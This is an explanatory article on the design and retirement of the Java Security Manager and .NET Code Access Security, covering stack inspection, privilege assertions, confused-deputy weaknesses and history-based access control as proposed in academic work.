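# The removal of the Java Security Manager and .NET Code Access Security

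## What were the two permission systems built to do?

The Java Security Manager and .NET Code Access Security were permission systems. Sun Microsystems shipped the Security Manager with the first version of Java in the mid-1990s, and Microsoft shipped Code Access Security with the .NET Framework in 2002. Each was part of a language runtime, the software that loads and runs a program. They let more trusted and less trusted code run in the same program with different rights. One component might be allowed to read files and open network connections, while another could do neither. A permission is a named right to do one kind of thing, such as reading a given directory, and a policy is the set of rules that determines which code receives which permissions.

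### Rights for users and rights for code

Operating systems already assigned permissions to users. If Alice may delete a file, any program she starts may delete it too. This works reasonably well as long as Alice or an administrator installed the program deliberately.

Java upset the arrangement with the applet, a small program in a web page that the browser downloads and runs automatically. Java came out in mid-1995 as part of Sun's browser, HotJava, and Netscape soon licensed it for Navigator, then the leading browser. People could now run a stranger's program by following a link, often without noticing. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) wrote in *Java Security*, an early study of the flaws in both browsers, that a casual reader of the web should not have to worry about malicious side effects from visiting a page. But under the operating system's rules, an applet would have all the rights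 of the person who opened the page.

Microsoft's designers were addressing the same problem. The developer of mobile code, which travels over a network to the machine that runs it, cannot know in advance who the users will be. Watkins and Lange (2002) concluded in *An Overview of Security in the .NET Framework* that rights must be assigned to code as well as to people. For example, a user may have permission to open a file when a program they have just downloaded does not.

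A browser could in principle have enforced these limits outside the runtime by putting each applet in a separate process, a running program whose memory the operating system walls off from all others. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues (1997) gave two reasons against this in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*. The first was that a browser had to run on many operating systems, which did not offer a common way to control the hardware's protection features. The second was that separate processes would have been too slow. On a Windows NT machine, the researchers timed a call between two software components at 230 microseconds when the components were in different processes and 0.2 microseconds when they shared one. They also found that Java programs crossed between more trusted and less trusted code roughly 30,000 times per second of processor time. At the slower rate, these crossings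 would have added six to eight seconds to each second of useful work, so the programs would have taken seven to nine times as long to run.

Those figures mix measurements from different machines, as Wallach and colleagues acknowledged. They also describe a naive design, since developers who work with hardware protection batch their calls to avoid the overhead. Even allowing for large errors, a thousandfold gap made a strong case in 1997 for an in-process sandbox, in which the runtime itself restricts code that shares a process with trusted code.

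Both systems left the operating system's controls in place. Watkins and Lange explained that an operation in .NET had to pass both the runtime's checks and the operating system's. In one of their examples, the runtime permits a program to write to a protected Windows directory, but the operating system would still refuse to open it.

### Memory safety, class libraries and the call stack

An in-process sandbox depends on memory safety, the guarantee that code can access only the data it has been given. If a program holds a list of ten numbers and tries to write to an eleventh place, Java stops the program with an error. A language such as C may overwrite whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who can choose what is written there can often take over the program. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (2025), by twenty-one specialists from universities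 and industry, attributes about two-thirds of the critical vulnerabilities in major systems such as Windows, Linux and Android to memory-safety errors.

This matters even more for a sandbox, because the applet and the code that restricts it share the same memory. An applet that could write anywhere in that memory could disable its own restrictions. Java relied on its type system, the rules about which operations code may perform on which data, to prevent applets from tampering with the Security Manager. Code compiled directly for the processor is not bound by these rules, so they cannot contain it. .NET therefore required such code to have full trust, meaning every permission. Code restricted to a limited set of permissions ran in partial trust.

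Memory safety alone does not limit how a program uses the services around it. Wallach and colleagues gave the example of the code that manages windows and keystrokes. Memory protection can stop a hostile program from reading that code's data directly, but not from tricking the code into reporting what the user types, including passwords.

Sun's engineers put Java's permission checks in its class library, the collection of ready-made code that comes with the language. Java programs never open a file themselves; they call a library function that does it for them. The engineers wrote these functions to call the Security Manager before doing anything sensitive. The whole Java 1.0 library had only eight packages with names beginning "java.", which made it feasible to check every dangerous operation, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that began the Security Manager's retirement.

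The check also had to establish which code was behind a request, so the runtime used the call stack, its record of which function called which. The stack has one entry, or frame, for each call that has not yet finished. For example, an applet drawing a chart might call a library function to draw a label, which calls another to load a font, which calls another to open the font file. The stack then holds a frame for each of these functions, with the applet's frame underneath. The runtime also kept track of where it had loaded each piece of code from, so it could tell that an applet was involved even though Sun's library had directly requested the file.

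### Java from 1.0 to 1.2

Java 1.0 placed no restrictions on code loaded from the local disk but treated all applets as untrusted. An applet could not access the file system, and it could open network connections only to the machine it had come from. These rules were easy to understand, but they prevented developers from writing many useful programs as applets. A word processor, for example, could not have saved a document.

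The simplicity was also somewhat deceptive. Li Gong, who joined Sun's Java division in 1996 and led the redesign of Java's security, later illustrated the problem with font files in *Java Security Architecture Revisited*. The library's display code should be able to read a font file to put text on the screen, even when an applet has asked for the text, but the applet should not have direct access to the file because it might alter it. In both cases, the system receives a request for the same file with an applet somewhere on the call stack. The early Security Manager told the two apart by counting the calls between itself and the nearest applet code and applying rules of thumb, which could go wrong whenever an engineer changed some other part of the system. Gong blamed this arrangement for many security holes.

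The font example is an instance of an older problem, the confused deputy, in which less trusted code gets trusted code to misuse its rights. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the administrators gave it the right to write there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had the right to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file. Every rule worked as intended, but the compiler held some authority from its owners and some from its user, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

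A class library acts as a deputy for every program that calls it, and it has full rights on the machine. If the Security Manager checked only the immediate caller, an applet could use the library's rights by calling it. If the Security Manager refused every request made with an applet on the call stack, the applet could not even display text. Much of the later design, including a way for trusted functions to authorize an operation on behalf of their callers, was meant to avoid both failures.

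Before rebuilding the sandbox, Sun loosened it in Java 1.1 by introducing signed applets. A digital signature lets a browser confirm who has endorsed a piece of code, but not who wrote it, because a third party can replace the original signature with another. If the user trusted the signer, the applet received the same rights as local code. Otherwise it was confined to the sandbox, with no level of trust in between. McGraw and Felten called this a black-and-white model in *An Introduction to Java 2 Security*, part of their 1999 book *Securing Java*. The Java library was also growing fast. Version 1.1 added database connections and the ability to call programs on other machines, among other things, so trusted code had more power to misuse.

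Java 1.2, which Sun released in 1998, stopped basing security decisions on whether code was local or remote. The designers instead adopted least privilege, the principle that code should hold only the rights its task needs. A spelling checker, for instance, needs to read its dictionary but does not need network access. The idea goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder described it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a right is misused. Both men later sat on the advisory council that reviewed Sun's redesign.

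The new unit was the protection domain, a grouping of code by its origin and signer, to which a policy grants permissions. A policy might let code from one directory read the files in a reports folder, let code signed by a particular company connect to one server, and give all other code no permissions. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* treats the old sandbox, which remained as a special case, as a protection domain with a fixed boundary. An application on the user's own disk could now hold fewer rights than an applet from the internet, but the Security Manager stayed off by default for programs started from the command line, so these limits applied to local code only if someone turned them on.

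Netscape regarded Java as a browser component and wanted a narrower security system designed around browser users, while Sun's Java division saw Java as a platform for servers and other machines too. The two companies' versions of Java diverged so much that their executives asked IBM for confidential, binding arbitration. Gong recalled that IBM announced its decision in favor of Sun's design on 15 October 1997. The decision meant that the Security Manager would have to control ordinary applications, which are a much larger and messier body of code than applets.

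### Evidence and code groups in .NET

Microsoft addressed the problem later and used graded trust from the start. .NET sets permissions for each assembly, a packaged piece of compiled code. When the runtime loads an assembly, the host program supplies evidence, which is information about the code that the runtime uses to determine the assembly's permissions. Evidence can include the assembly's source web address or directory, its publisher's signature, a numerical fingerprint of its contents, or its zone, a broad category such as "Internet" or "My Computer" that Microsoft took from its Internet Explorer browser.

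A policy used code groups to turn this evidence into rights. Each code group paired a condition with a permission set, which is a named group of permissions, and the code groups formed a tree. Watkins and Lange worked through the example of an assembly that came from Monash University's website and carried the cryptographic name of the university's m-commerce centre. The runtime started at the root of the tree, a group that matched all code and granted nothing. It skipped the branch for code from the local computer because the condition failed. The Internet branch matched and granted a limited set of permissions: some use of the screen and a private storage area, but no access to the file system or to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Under that branch, the group for Microsoft's website did not match, but the groups for Monash's website and the centre's cryptographic name did,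 and each added permissions. The assembly received the combined permissions of all the groups it matched.

That sum covered only one level of policy. There were separate levels for the enterprise, the machine, the user and the individual application, and an assembly normally kept only the permissions that every level granted. A company could therefore forbid something on all its computers, even if a user's own settings allowed it. Developers could also declare a minimum set of permissions without which their assembly would not run, or refuse permissions that the policy would otherwise have given it.

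The defaults gave code from the local disk far more trust than code from anywhere else. Watkins and Lange warned that a cautious user who saved a program to disk before running it, as browsers had long encouraged, therefore gave it more power than a user who ran it straight from the web.

### Malice and accident

Both systems could protect against malicious code from outside, such as an applet written to steal documents, and against accidental flaws in code that users have good reason to trust. For example, an image-processing library on a web server might have a bug that lets a visitor choose which file it opens. If the library has all the server's rights, the visitor may be able to read the customer database, but if it can read only the images folder, the bug exposes only images. In Java 1.2 the policy could impose that limit on local code, and in .NET a developer could impose it by refusing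 permissions the assembly did not need.

Gong ranked the threats in that order. The design was aimed mainly at hostile code. It also helped with honest mistakes, but only within limits. For example, it could not protect a program that passed unchecked input to a database, because the program needs permission to use the database.

Sun and Microsoft each used a single mechanism against both threats, but the threats also set very different standards of success. A barrier that contains most mistakes is worth having even if it has a gap, but an attacker will look for the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder insisted on this distinction long before either system existed. They thought bypassable mechanisms were very useful for preventing mistakes but of little value as protection. The threats also require different amounts of policy work. A browser maker can write one strict policy for all applets, which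 need very few permissions, whereas guarding against accidents in local code means working out what each application and each of its libraries legitimately does.

Java's maintainers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, which kept its programming interface but not the protection it provided. Microsoft began phasing out Code Access Security with .NET Framework 4 in 2010 and left it out of modern .NET, although the old .NET Framework still contains the code for it.

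## How did stack inspection decide whether to allow an operation?

Stack inspection allowed or refused an operation by checking the permissions of the code on the call stack. In general, every function with an unfinished call needed the permission, so an applet could not gain a right by calling a library that had it. The exception was a privilege assertion, which a trusted function used to make the check ignore its callers. By 1998 Netscape, Sun and Microsoft each had a version of stack inspection for Java, and Microsoft later built the mechanism into .NET.

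### Walking the stack

In *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, Wallach and Felten (1998) began with a simplified version of stack inspection, close to the one inside Netscape Navigator 3.0. This version has only two kinds of code, system and untrusted. A system function that is about to do something dangerous can set a flag on its own frame, and the flag disappears when the function returns. Untrusted code cannot set the flag. Before the library opens a file, it searches the stack from the newest frame to the oldest. It allows the operation if it finds a flagged frame before an untrusted one, and refuses if it finds an untrusted frame first.

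This solves Gong's font problem without anyone having to count calls. When an applet calls the library to draw text, the library's display function sets its flag before opening the font file, and the search ends there. When the applet tries to open the font file itself, no flagged frame stops the search, so it reaches the applet and the library denies access.

The full systems had many kinds of code and many permissions, with a separate assertion for each permission. Wallach and Felten gave an algorithm that covered all three companies' versions. In slightly simplified form, it is:

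```
check(permission):
    for each frame, from newest to oldest:
        if the policy denies the permission to this frame's code:
            refuse
        if this frame has asserted the permission:
            allow
        if this frame has disabled the permission:
            refuse
    at the end of the stack:
        Netscape: refuse
        Sun and Microsoft: allow
```

The policy test comes before the assertion test, so an assertion works only if the code making it already has the permission. If an applet without permission to read files asserts that permission, the check still fails at the applet's frame.

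The check walks the stack from the newest frame to the oldest, so an assertion doesn't cover less trusted code called after it. Suppose a library function asserts its right to read files and then calls an applet's function, which lacks that right. The check reaches the applet's frame before the assertion and fails. Oracle's Java documentation gives the general rule that an assertion helps only if everything called after it, directly or indirectly, also has the permission. The assertion ends when the privileged block of code finishes.

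The three companies disagreed about what to do when the walk reached the end of the stack without meeting an assertion or a frame that lacked the permission. Netscape refused the operation, so even fully trusted code had to assert a permission before using it. This guarded against trusted code using a dangerous permission by accident. Sun and Microsoft allowed the operation because every function on the stack had the permission, so a program containing only trusted code needed no assertions.

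### A library that must assert its own rights

Ordinary library functions needed assertions as well. Java's `LocalDateTime.now()`, which returns the current date and time, has to read a time-zone database file that comes with the language, but an application may need the time without having permission to read files. Mullan and Buckley used this as their example of the work that the permission system imposed on Java's own developers in *JEP 486*, the proposal that disabled the Security Manager in Java 24.

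When the application calls `now()`, the date-and-time library uses `doPrivileged`, Java's form of privilege assertion, and then opens the database file. The check starts with the newest frames, which belong to Java's file-handling code and have every permission. It then reaches the date-and-time library, which has the permission and has asserted it. The check stops there and allows the operation without examining the application's frame.

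If the library's developers had left out the assertion, the check would have continued to the application and failed. The application's developer would then have had to give the application permission to read the file just to get the time. The assertion is safe because the application has no control over which file the library opens and gets only the time, not access to the file system.

Mullan and Buckley counted over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to assert them. The developers had to get both the checks and these exceptions to them right.

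Often a trusted function has to check one permission before it asserts another. *A Simple Semantics and Static Analysis for Java Security* (Banerjee and Naumann, 2001) illustrates this with a password file. Users have permission to change a password but not to write to the file, while system code has both permissions. The system function `writepass` checks for the write permission and then writes to the file. Another system function, `passwd`, checks that its caller may change passwords, asserts the write permission and calls `writepass`.

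A user's program that calls `writepass` directly fails, even if it first asserts the write permission, because the check reaches the user's frame, which lacks that permission. The program can succeed by calling `passwd`, but it must first assert its own permission to change passwords, because in Banerjee and Naumann's model, as in Netscape's, a check fails if it reaches the end of the stack without finding an assertion.

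### The same rules as sets

Programmers usually thought of stack inspection in terms of frames and walks, which made it hard to say what it guaranteed. Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, therefore described it with a small model programming language. They were at Microsoft Research, and their work grew out of a study of the mechanism in .NET. Their model keeps track of two sets of permissions as a program runs:

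- **S, the static permissions**, contains everything the policy gives to the code that is running now.
- **D, the dynamic permissions**, contains the permissions that would pass a check now. D never includes anything outside S.

Three rules determine what happens to these sets:

- **Entering a frame.** When the program enters code whose permissions are R, S becomes R and D becomes D ∩ R, the permissions that are in both D and R.
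- **Granting.** When code grants R, S stays the same and D becomes D ∪ (R ∩ S). In other words, D gains those permissions in R that the code itself has. "Grant" is the model's name for a privilege assertion.
- **Testing.** A test of R succeeds when R ⊆ D, meaning that D contains every permission in R.

When a function or a grant finishes, S and D return to their previous values. The model starts with every permission in both sets, which matches Sun's and Microsoft's rule for the end of the stack.

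Fournet and Gordon's examples use two permissions, one for the screen and one for files. System code has both, but an applet has only the screen permission. The system function `readFile` tests for the file permission and then returns the contents of the file the caller names. `displayFile` calls `readFile` and puts the result on the screen. `readVersion` grants the file permission and then calls `readFile` on the file that contains the operating system's version number.

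The table shows what happens when an applet calls each of these functions.

| Applet's request | Step | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a secret file directly | Applet runs | {screen} | {screen} |
| | Enter `readFile` | {screen, file} | {screen} |
| | Test {file} | | Fails |
| Display a secret file through trusted code | Applet runs | {screen} | {screen} |
| | Enter `displayFile` | {screen, file} | {screen} |
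| | Enter `readFile` | {screen, file} | {screen} |
| | Test {file} | | Fails |
| Read the system version | Applet runs | {screen} | {screen} |
| | Enter `readVersion` | {screen, file} | {screen} |
| | Grant {file} | {screen, file} | {screen, file} |
| | Enter `readFile` | {screen, file} | {screen, file} |
| | Test {file} | | Succeeds |

In the direct case, `readFile` is system code, so S includes the file permission. But the applet's frame has already removed that permission from D, and entering another frame cannot restore it.

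The second case is an attempt to create a confused deputy. The immediate caller of `readFile` is `displayFile`, which has the file permission, but the test fails because D still reflects the applet's lack of it.

In the last case, the grant turns D into {screen} ∪ ({file} ∩ {screen, file}), which is {screen, file}. The applet receives the version number but cannot choose a different file. If the applet tried the same grant itself, S would be only {screen}, and D would become {screen} ∪ ({file} ∩ {screen}), which is still {screen}.

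The rules also cover trusted code that calls less trusted code. A library may call a function on an applet's object to get a text description of it. During that call, D shrinks to the applet's permissions, so the applet cannot use the library's greater rights. These protections last only until the calls finish, so an applet can still influence trusted code through a value it returns.

### Lazy checking and security-passing style

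The set rules describe an eager system, which works out the new permissions each time the program enters or leaves a protection domain. Java and .NET instead used lazy checking, examining the stack to work out permissions only when a function triggered a check.

Oracle explained that Java used lazy checking because programs cross between protection domains much more often than they request permission checks. An eager system would therefore do a lot of updating that no check used. Lazy checking makes each check slower, but Sun's engineers found the performance acceptable.

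The two approaches reach the same result. Banerjee and Naumann proved this for their model and reduced the lazy walk to a short recursive rule. A stack has a permission if the code in its newest frame has that permission and either that frame has asserted it or the rest of the stack has it. An empty stack has no permissions.

Wallach and Felten proposed a form of eager checking called security-passing style. When the runtime loads a program, a tool rewrites every function to take an extra, hidden argument that describes the current security state. Each function passes the state on to the functions it calls. A security check reads this argument instead of searching the stack.

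The state fits into a single argument however deep the stack grows. Wallach and Felten represented it as a set of statements such as "A, quoting B, authorizes reading this file", where A and B are the sources of code on the stack. They showed that reordering or repeating the names in a statement does not affect the result. A system has a limited number of sources and permissions, so the number of different states is finite, and the rewritten program can pass along a compact code for its state.

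A rewritten program could run on any Java runtime, even one without stack inspection. Wallach and Felten also planned to extend the idea to calls between computers. The calling program would send its security state with the request, and the receiving computer would rely on that state only as far as it trusted the sender's runtime. They were still building the system when they published, and the mainstream runtimes kept lazy checking.

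Lazy checking makes it harder for compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions, to optimize programs safely. Compilers often rearrange calls to make programs faster, which is normally harmless if the program still gives the same result. Under stack inspection, though, a rearrangement that removes a frame can change a security decision.

Tail-call elimination is one such optimization. If the last thing a function does is call another function, the compiler can discard the first function's frame, since it has no work left to do. Fournet and Gordon showed that if the compiler did this for the applet's call to `displayFile`, the applet's frame would disappear before the check, which would then find only system code and allow the applet to display the secret file. Most implementations therefore restricted or banned the optimization, although Fournet and Gordon proved that it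 was safe in many common cases, such as when the called function has no permissions beyond those of its caller and the caller has made no grant.

### New threads

A thread is a sequence of calls that can run at the same time as others in the same program. Each thread has its own stack, so stack inspection needs a rule for what happens when restricted code causes a new thread to start.

Suppose an applet asks a trusted library to load a file in the background, and the library starts a new thread to do it. If the new thread's stack contains only library code, a check there will not take the applet's permissions into account. The library might then open a file that the applet has no right to read and give the applet its contents. Oracle did not regard an empty stack as a vulnerability in itself, but feared that it would lead developers to make this kind of mistake, because they might reasonably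 expect a new thread to keep its parent's restrictions.

When one thread creates another, Java takes a snapshot of the parent thread's security context. If a check reaches the end of the new thread's stack, it continues into the snapshot. A thread that starts another thread passes on its own inherited restrictions, so code cannot escape them by creating a chain of threads. A trusted function in the new thread can still make a privilege assertion, which normally ends the check before it reaches the snapshot.

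In terms of Fournet and Gordon's sets, the runtime works out D when it creates the thread and uses D to build the first frame of the new stack. Netscape's new threads instead began with no asserted permissions, so a check that reached the end of the stack would fail as usual.

When one thread gave a job to another that was already running, no thread was created, so Java did not take a snapshot automatically. Developers could take one themselves and send it with the job. The receiving thread could then check a permission against the snapshot, or run the job so that permission checks had to pass against both its own stack and the snapshot.

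### Demand, Assert and LinkDemand in .NET

.NET gave developers separate commands for checking permissions and for changing the outcome of a check. Demand, the basic check, walked the stack every time the program called the function that contained it. Assert was .NET's form of privilege assertion.

An Assert could cover a broader permission than the one later demanded. In an example from Microsoft's *Using the Assert Method*, assembly A calls B, B calls C, C calls E and E calls F. C has permission to read every file on the C drive and asserts it. E and F have permission to read only text files there, and A and B have neither permission. When a Demand in F requires permission to read text files, the walk finds that E has it and then reaches C. Permission to read every file includes permission to read text files, so the walk stops and the check succeeds. C's Assert would not have covered a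 Demand for permission to write to the drive, because C asserted only permission to read.

To use Assert, an assembly needed both the permission it wanted to assert and a special permission to make assertions. Microsoft also told library developers to make the appropriate checks before asserting. For example, a library might delete files by calling a Windows function directly, which required permission to run unmanaged code (code outside the runtime's control). The library was supposed to demand that its callers have permission to write to the named file, then assert its own permission to call the Windows function, which most callers would not have.

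A library function should not assert the right to write to files if the caller chooses the file name, because that would give every caller the library's access, much as the compiler at Tymshare gave its users access to the billing file. A function that always writes to one fixed log file does not have this problem.

LinkDemand had less overhead than a full Demand. Microsoft's *Demand vs. LinkDemand* explained that it checked only the immediate caller, when the runtime compiled the calling code. Once the caller had passed, later calls added no overhead. Microsoft's *Link Demands* warned that checking only the immediate caller left code open to luring attacks, another name for the confused deputy problem. A full Demand would have caught the less trusted caller further up the stack.

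### Why Deny did not work as a sandbox

Two more commands let a function restrict the code it called. Deny made later Demands for a particular permission fail, even if every caller had that permission. With PermitOnly, the function listed the permissions for which Demands could still succeed, and Demands for any others failed.

Deny and PermitOnly were unsuitable for sandboxing, though both looked like easy ways to do it. *Deny and PermitOnly Are Not For Sandboxing*, a Microsoft article, showed why an application could not reliably keep an add-in from opening files by denying the file permission before calling it. In the article's example, the application and the add-in both have full trust. The table follows a Demand for file access through the stack, first when the add-in opens a file and then when its author has added an Assert.

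| Frame, newest first | Without an Assert | With an Assert |
|---|---|---|
| `File.Open` | Demands file access | Demands file access |
| `AddIn.Run` | Has the permission, so the walk continues | Has the permission and asserts it, so the walk stops and access succeeds |
| `App.RunAddIns` | Has used Deny, so access fails | The walk never gets here |
| `App.Main` | The walk never gets here | The walk never gets here |

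The add-in's Assert is in a newer frame than the application's Deny, so the walk reaches the Assert first and stops. An Assert can override PermitOnly in the same way. But if a function makes an Assert and then calls another function that uses Deny, the walk reaches the Deny first and the check fails, as Microsoft's *All About Assert Part IV* pointed out.

In terms of Fournet and Gordon's sets, Deny in effect removes the file permission from D, but the policy still gives the add-in every permission, so S contains them all when the add-in runs. The add-in's Assert therefore puts the file permission back into D, just as the grant in `readVersion` did, so a reliable sandbox has to reduce S.

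This required the add-in to have both the file permission and the right to make assertions, which fully trusted code had. LinkDemand provided another way around Deny, without an Assert. .NET's `Process` class, which can start other programs, used a LinkDemand for full trust. A fully trusted add-in would pass that check, and because LinkDemand did not walk the stack, the application's Deny would have no effect.

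Microsoft recommended loading the add-in into a separate application domain, a subdivision of a .NET process, with a limited set of permissions. The add-in could not then use Assert to gain any permission outside that set. Deny was still useful when nobody was trying to get around it. A developer could use it to catch mistakes in their own code, such as opening a file in a part of the program that should never need one, or to test which permissions a function required.

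Microsoft nevertheless deprecated Deny in .NET Framework 4. *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model* (Dai, 2009) said that using it was "always a security hole". Programs that called Deny now stopped with an error by default, although developers could restore the old behavior with a compatibility setting. In June 2009, Microsoft's *New Security Model* had listed PermitOnly as obsolete too. That November, Dai reported that PermitOnly would stay for a few unusual cases, but discouraged developers from using it.

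## What could stack inspection not see?

Stack inspection checked only the calls that were still in progress. When a function returned, the runtime discarded its frame, so later checks did not include it, even if trusted code was acting on its result. An applet without permission to read files could therefore sometimes choose a file for trusted code to open, if the applet's call had already returned.

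### A file name from untrusted code

Fournet and Gordon gave the example of a trusted function called `foolishDisplayFile`. It takes another function as input, calls it to get a file name, and then calls `displayFile` to show the file on the screen. Suppose a trusted program calls `foolishDisplayFile` with an applet's function that returns the name of a secret file.

At the start, the static permissions S and the dynamic permissions D both contain the screen and file permissions. While the applet's function runs, both sets shrink to {screen}, so the function cannot open the file itself. But it only has to return a name, which requires no permission. When it returns, the runtime removes the applet's frame and restores both sets to {screen, file}. When `displayFile` calls `readFile`, the test for the file permission succeeds and the secret file appears on the screen.

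The same test fails when the applet calls `displayFile` itself, yet the applet chooses the file in both cases.

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) described a more realistic version. A program asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file, the plug-in returns the path of a password file, and the program deletes it. Abadi and Fournet thought it impractical to rely on the program's developers to check the name. Many developers had written libraries without considering such attacks, and part of the appeal of stack inspection was that nobody would have to rewrite those libraries. In object-oriented languages, the runtime may also choose which version of a function to call as the program runs, so developers may not know that a call will reach untrusted code.

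### A closure that runs later

Fournet and Gordon's other example uses a closure, which is a function packaged with the values it needs when it runs. The trusted function `fileHandler` takes a file name and another function, and returns a closure that will read the file and pass its contents to that function. A trusted program, `main`, calls an applet. The applet calls `fileHandler` with the name of a secret file and its own function, `leak`, then returns the resulting closure to `main`, which runs it.

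| Step | Calls in progress | D |
|---|---|---|
| `main` calls the applet | `main`, applet | {screen} |
| The applet gets a closure from `fileHandler` | `main`, applet, `fileHandler` | {screen} |
| The applet returns the closure | `main` | {screen, file} |
| `main` runs the closure, which calls `readFile` | `main`, closure, `readFile` | {screen, file} |
| `readFile` tests for {file} | `main`, closure, `readFile` | Succeeds |
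| The closure passes the contents to `leak` | `main`, closure, `leak` | {screen} |

When the test runs, all the code on the stack is trusted. `leak` lacks the file permission but does not need it, because it receives the contents as ordinary data.

This is harder to guard against than a bad file name, which a careful program can check, because `main` cannot look inside the closure. Fournet and Gordon considered the pattern very common in object-oriented programs, since any object that untrusted code returns may contain values that the untrusted code chose.

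`fileHandler` could check for the file permission before it builds the closure, but its developers would then have to know every permission that the closure will use. Abadi and Fournet discussed a `Task` object that deletes a file when started. The file library defines which permissions a deletion requires, and the developers of `Task` may not know them. Alternatively, the runtime could store D with the closure and restore it when the closure runs. Java and .NET did something like this when they started new threads, but not for closures in general.

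### Shared data, inheritance and exceptions

Untrusted code can also influence trusted code through shared data, inheritance, exceptions, concurrency and the loading of code at runtime. Fournet and Gordon noted that stack inspection did not deal with any of these, so developers had to address them separately.

*Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) gives an example with shared data. A trusted library keeps the name of its log file in a variable that any code can change. When called, the library asserts its right to write files and opens the log. An untrusted program can set the variable to the path of a password file and then call the library, which overwrites the passwords. The untrusted program is still on the stack in this case, but the check stops at the library's privilege assertion before reaching that program.

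Inheritance lets a developer reuse a class, a unit of object-oriented code, while replacing some of its functions. An exception is an error signal that ends the current call and passes control to a handler in one of its callers. Abadi and Fournet give an example that uses both. A trusted class calls a function named `proceed` and deletes a temporary file if `proceed` fails. A plug-in inherits from this class and replaces `proceed` with a version that changes the stored file name to that of a password file and then raises a false "out of memory" exception. The exception ends the plug-in's call and removes its frame from the stack before the trusted handler deletes the password file.

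These were small demonstration programs, but Pistoia and colleagues reported a similar weakness in Eclipse, though not an actual attack. Programmers were rewriting the core of this development tool to run with the Security Manager turned on. One component asserted its right to read a system setting, but a component without permission to read that setting had supplied its name through a series of other functions. Removing the assertion would not have helped, because the component that supplied the name was no longer on the stack.

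The gaps made it hard to say what stack inspection guaranteed. Fournet and Gordon proved that untrusted code could do nothing dangerous on its own. They also proved that it could not cause trusted code to do anything dangerous, but only if the trusted code discarded the untrusted code's results and asserted no privileges beyond the untrusted code's own permissions. Programs usually call a plug-in for its results, so the second guarantee does not apply to many uses of plug-ins. Fournet and Gordon still considered stack inspection effective in practice.

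### Inlining and tail calls

Tail-call elimination could let an applet display a secret file, and it could also make a legitimate request fail. `readVersion` asserts the file permission and ends by calling `readFile`. If the compiler discards the frame of `readVersion` when it makes this call, the assertion is lost too, and an applet's request for the version number fails.

Inlining causes similar trouble. To avoid the overhead of a call, the compiler copies a function's body into its caller. If the two have different permissions, the copied code runs with the caller's permissions. Fournet and Gordon concluded that this effectively ruled out inlining between components before the runtime had applied the security policy, but they proved that a limited form was safe within one component. According to Abadi and Fournet, .NET restricted inlining because of stack inspection.

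Losing tail-call elimination matters most in programs that repeat work by calling functions instead of using loops. In *A Tail-Recursive Semantics for Stack Inspections* (2003), Clements and Felleisen considered an applet function and a library function that keep calling each other, each as its last action. Without the optimization, every call adds a frame and the program eventually runs out of memory. They reported that Java's designers thought the optimization was incompatible with stack inspection and left it out partly for that reason.

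Clements and Felleisen proved that tail-call optimization is compatible with stack inspection. For any one permission, the result of a check depends only on the newest frame that either lacks the permission or has asserted it. The runtime can therefore discard a frame if it first records, in a small table attached to the remaining stack, which permissions the frame lacked or had asserted.

Suppose the applet has permissions a and b, and the library has b and c. The applet's first call marks c in the table as missing, and the library's first call marks a as missing. After that, the table stays the same however many times the two functions call each other. A check for b passes, and a check for a or c fails. Clements and Felleisen proved that memory use grows no faster than with ordinary tail-call elimination.

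Their proof was for an abstract machine, and they only predicted that a real runtime would perform as well as one with conventional stack inspection. The table also produces the same access decisions as walking the stack, so it doesn't solve the problems with returned file names or closures.

### Stricter rules for values

Fournet and Gordon proposed variants of stack inspection that would catch these cases. In the strictest variant, a value carries the permissions of the code that produced it, and any call that uses the value runs with no more than those permissions. The file name in the `foolishDisplayFile` example would carry {screen}, so `displayFile` would run with D = {screen} and the test for the file permission would fail. They proved that, under this rule, untrusted code cannot affect whether trusted code does something dangerous.

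The rule would also block a lot of legitimate code. If a plug-in suggested a name for a report, a trusted program could not save the report under that name, even after checking it. Fournet and Gordon left privilege assertions out of these variants for simplicity, so the program would have no way to take responsibility for the name.

A milder variant applies the applet's permissions to any function the applet returns. The closure from `fileHandler` would run with D = {screen} and fail to read the secret file, but a harmless closure that read a help file would also fail. This variant would not stop the file name trick either, because a name is data and the limit takes effect only when a returned function runs.

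To enforce either variant, the runtime has to attach security information to values as well as walk the stack. Fournet and Gordon had not implemented either variant.

### History-based access control

Abadi and Fournet proposed a simpler remedy, which tracks the code that has run and ignores where individual values came from. Each thread has one set of current rights, D. Whenever code with permissions R runs, D becomes D ∩ R, and D does not grow again when that code returns.

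In the temporary file example, D contains every permission until the program calls the plug-in, which has no right to delete files. D then loses that right and does not regain it when the plug-in returns, so the program's attempt to delete the password file fails. The same rule stops the closure and the false "out of memory" error. Banerjee and Naumann say that history-based access control protects callers as well as the functions they call.

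Acharya and Edjlali had already used a program's history to control access in Deeds, a system for Java they presented in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (1997). Deeds recorded the sensitive requests a program had made, whereas Abadi and Fournet's method recorded which code had run.

Their method also lets a permission check read D instead of walking the stack. Tail-call elimination is safe because stack frames no longer affect security, and inlining is safe if the compiler also copies the instruction that updates D.

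Trusted code often has good reason to continue with its full rights after calling a plug-in, so Abadi and Fournet added a construct called Accept. The program saves its current rights, calls the plug-in, checks the result and restores the rights it lost. If the program rejects the result by raising an exception that ends the Accept block, it doesn't regain those rights. A separate construct, Grant, serves as a privilege assertion.

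Putting an Accept around every call to less trusted code would reproduce stack inspection, so the two approaches differ in their defaults. If a developer forgets about the plug-in, stack inspection leaves a security hole, while the history-based rule stops the program with an error. Each Accept also marks a place for a security reviewer to look.

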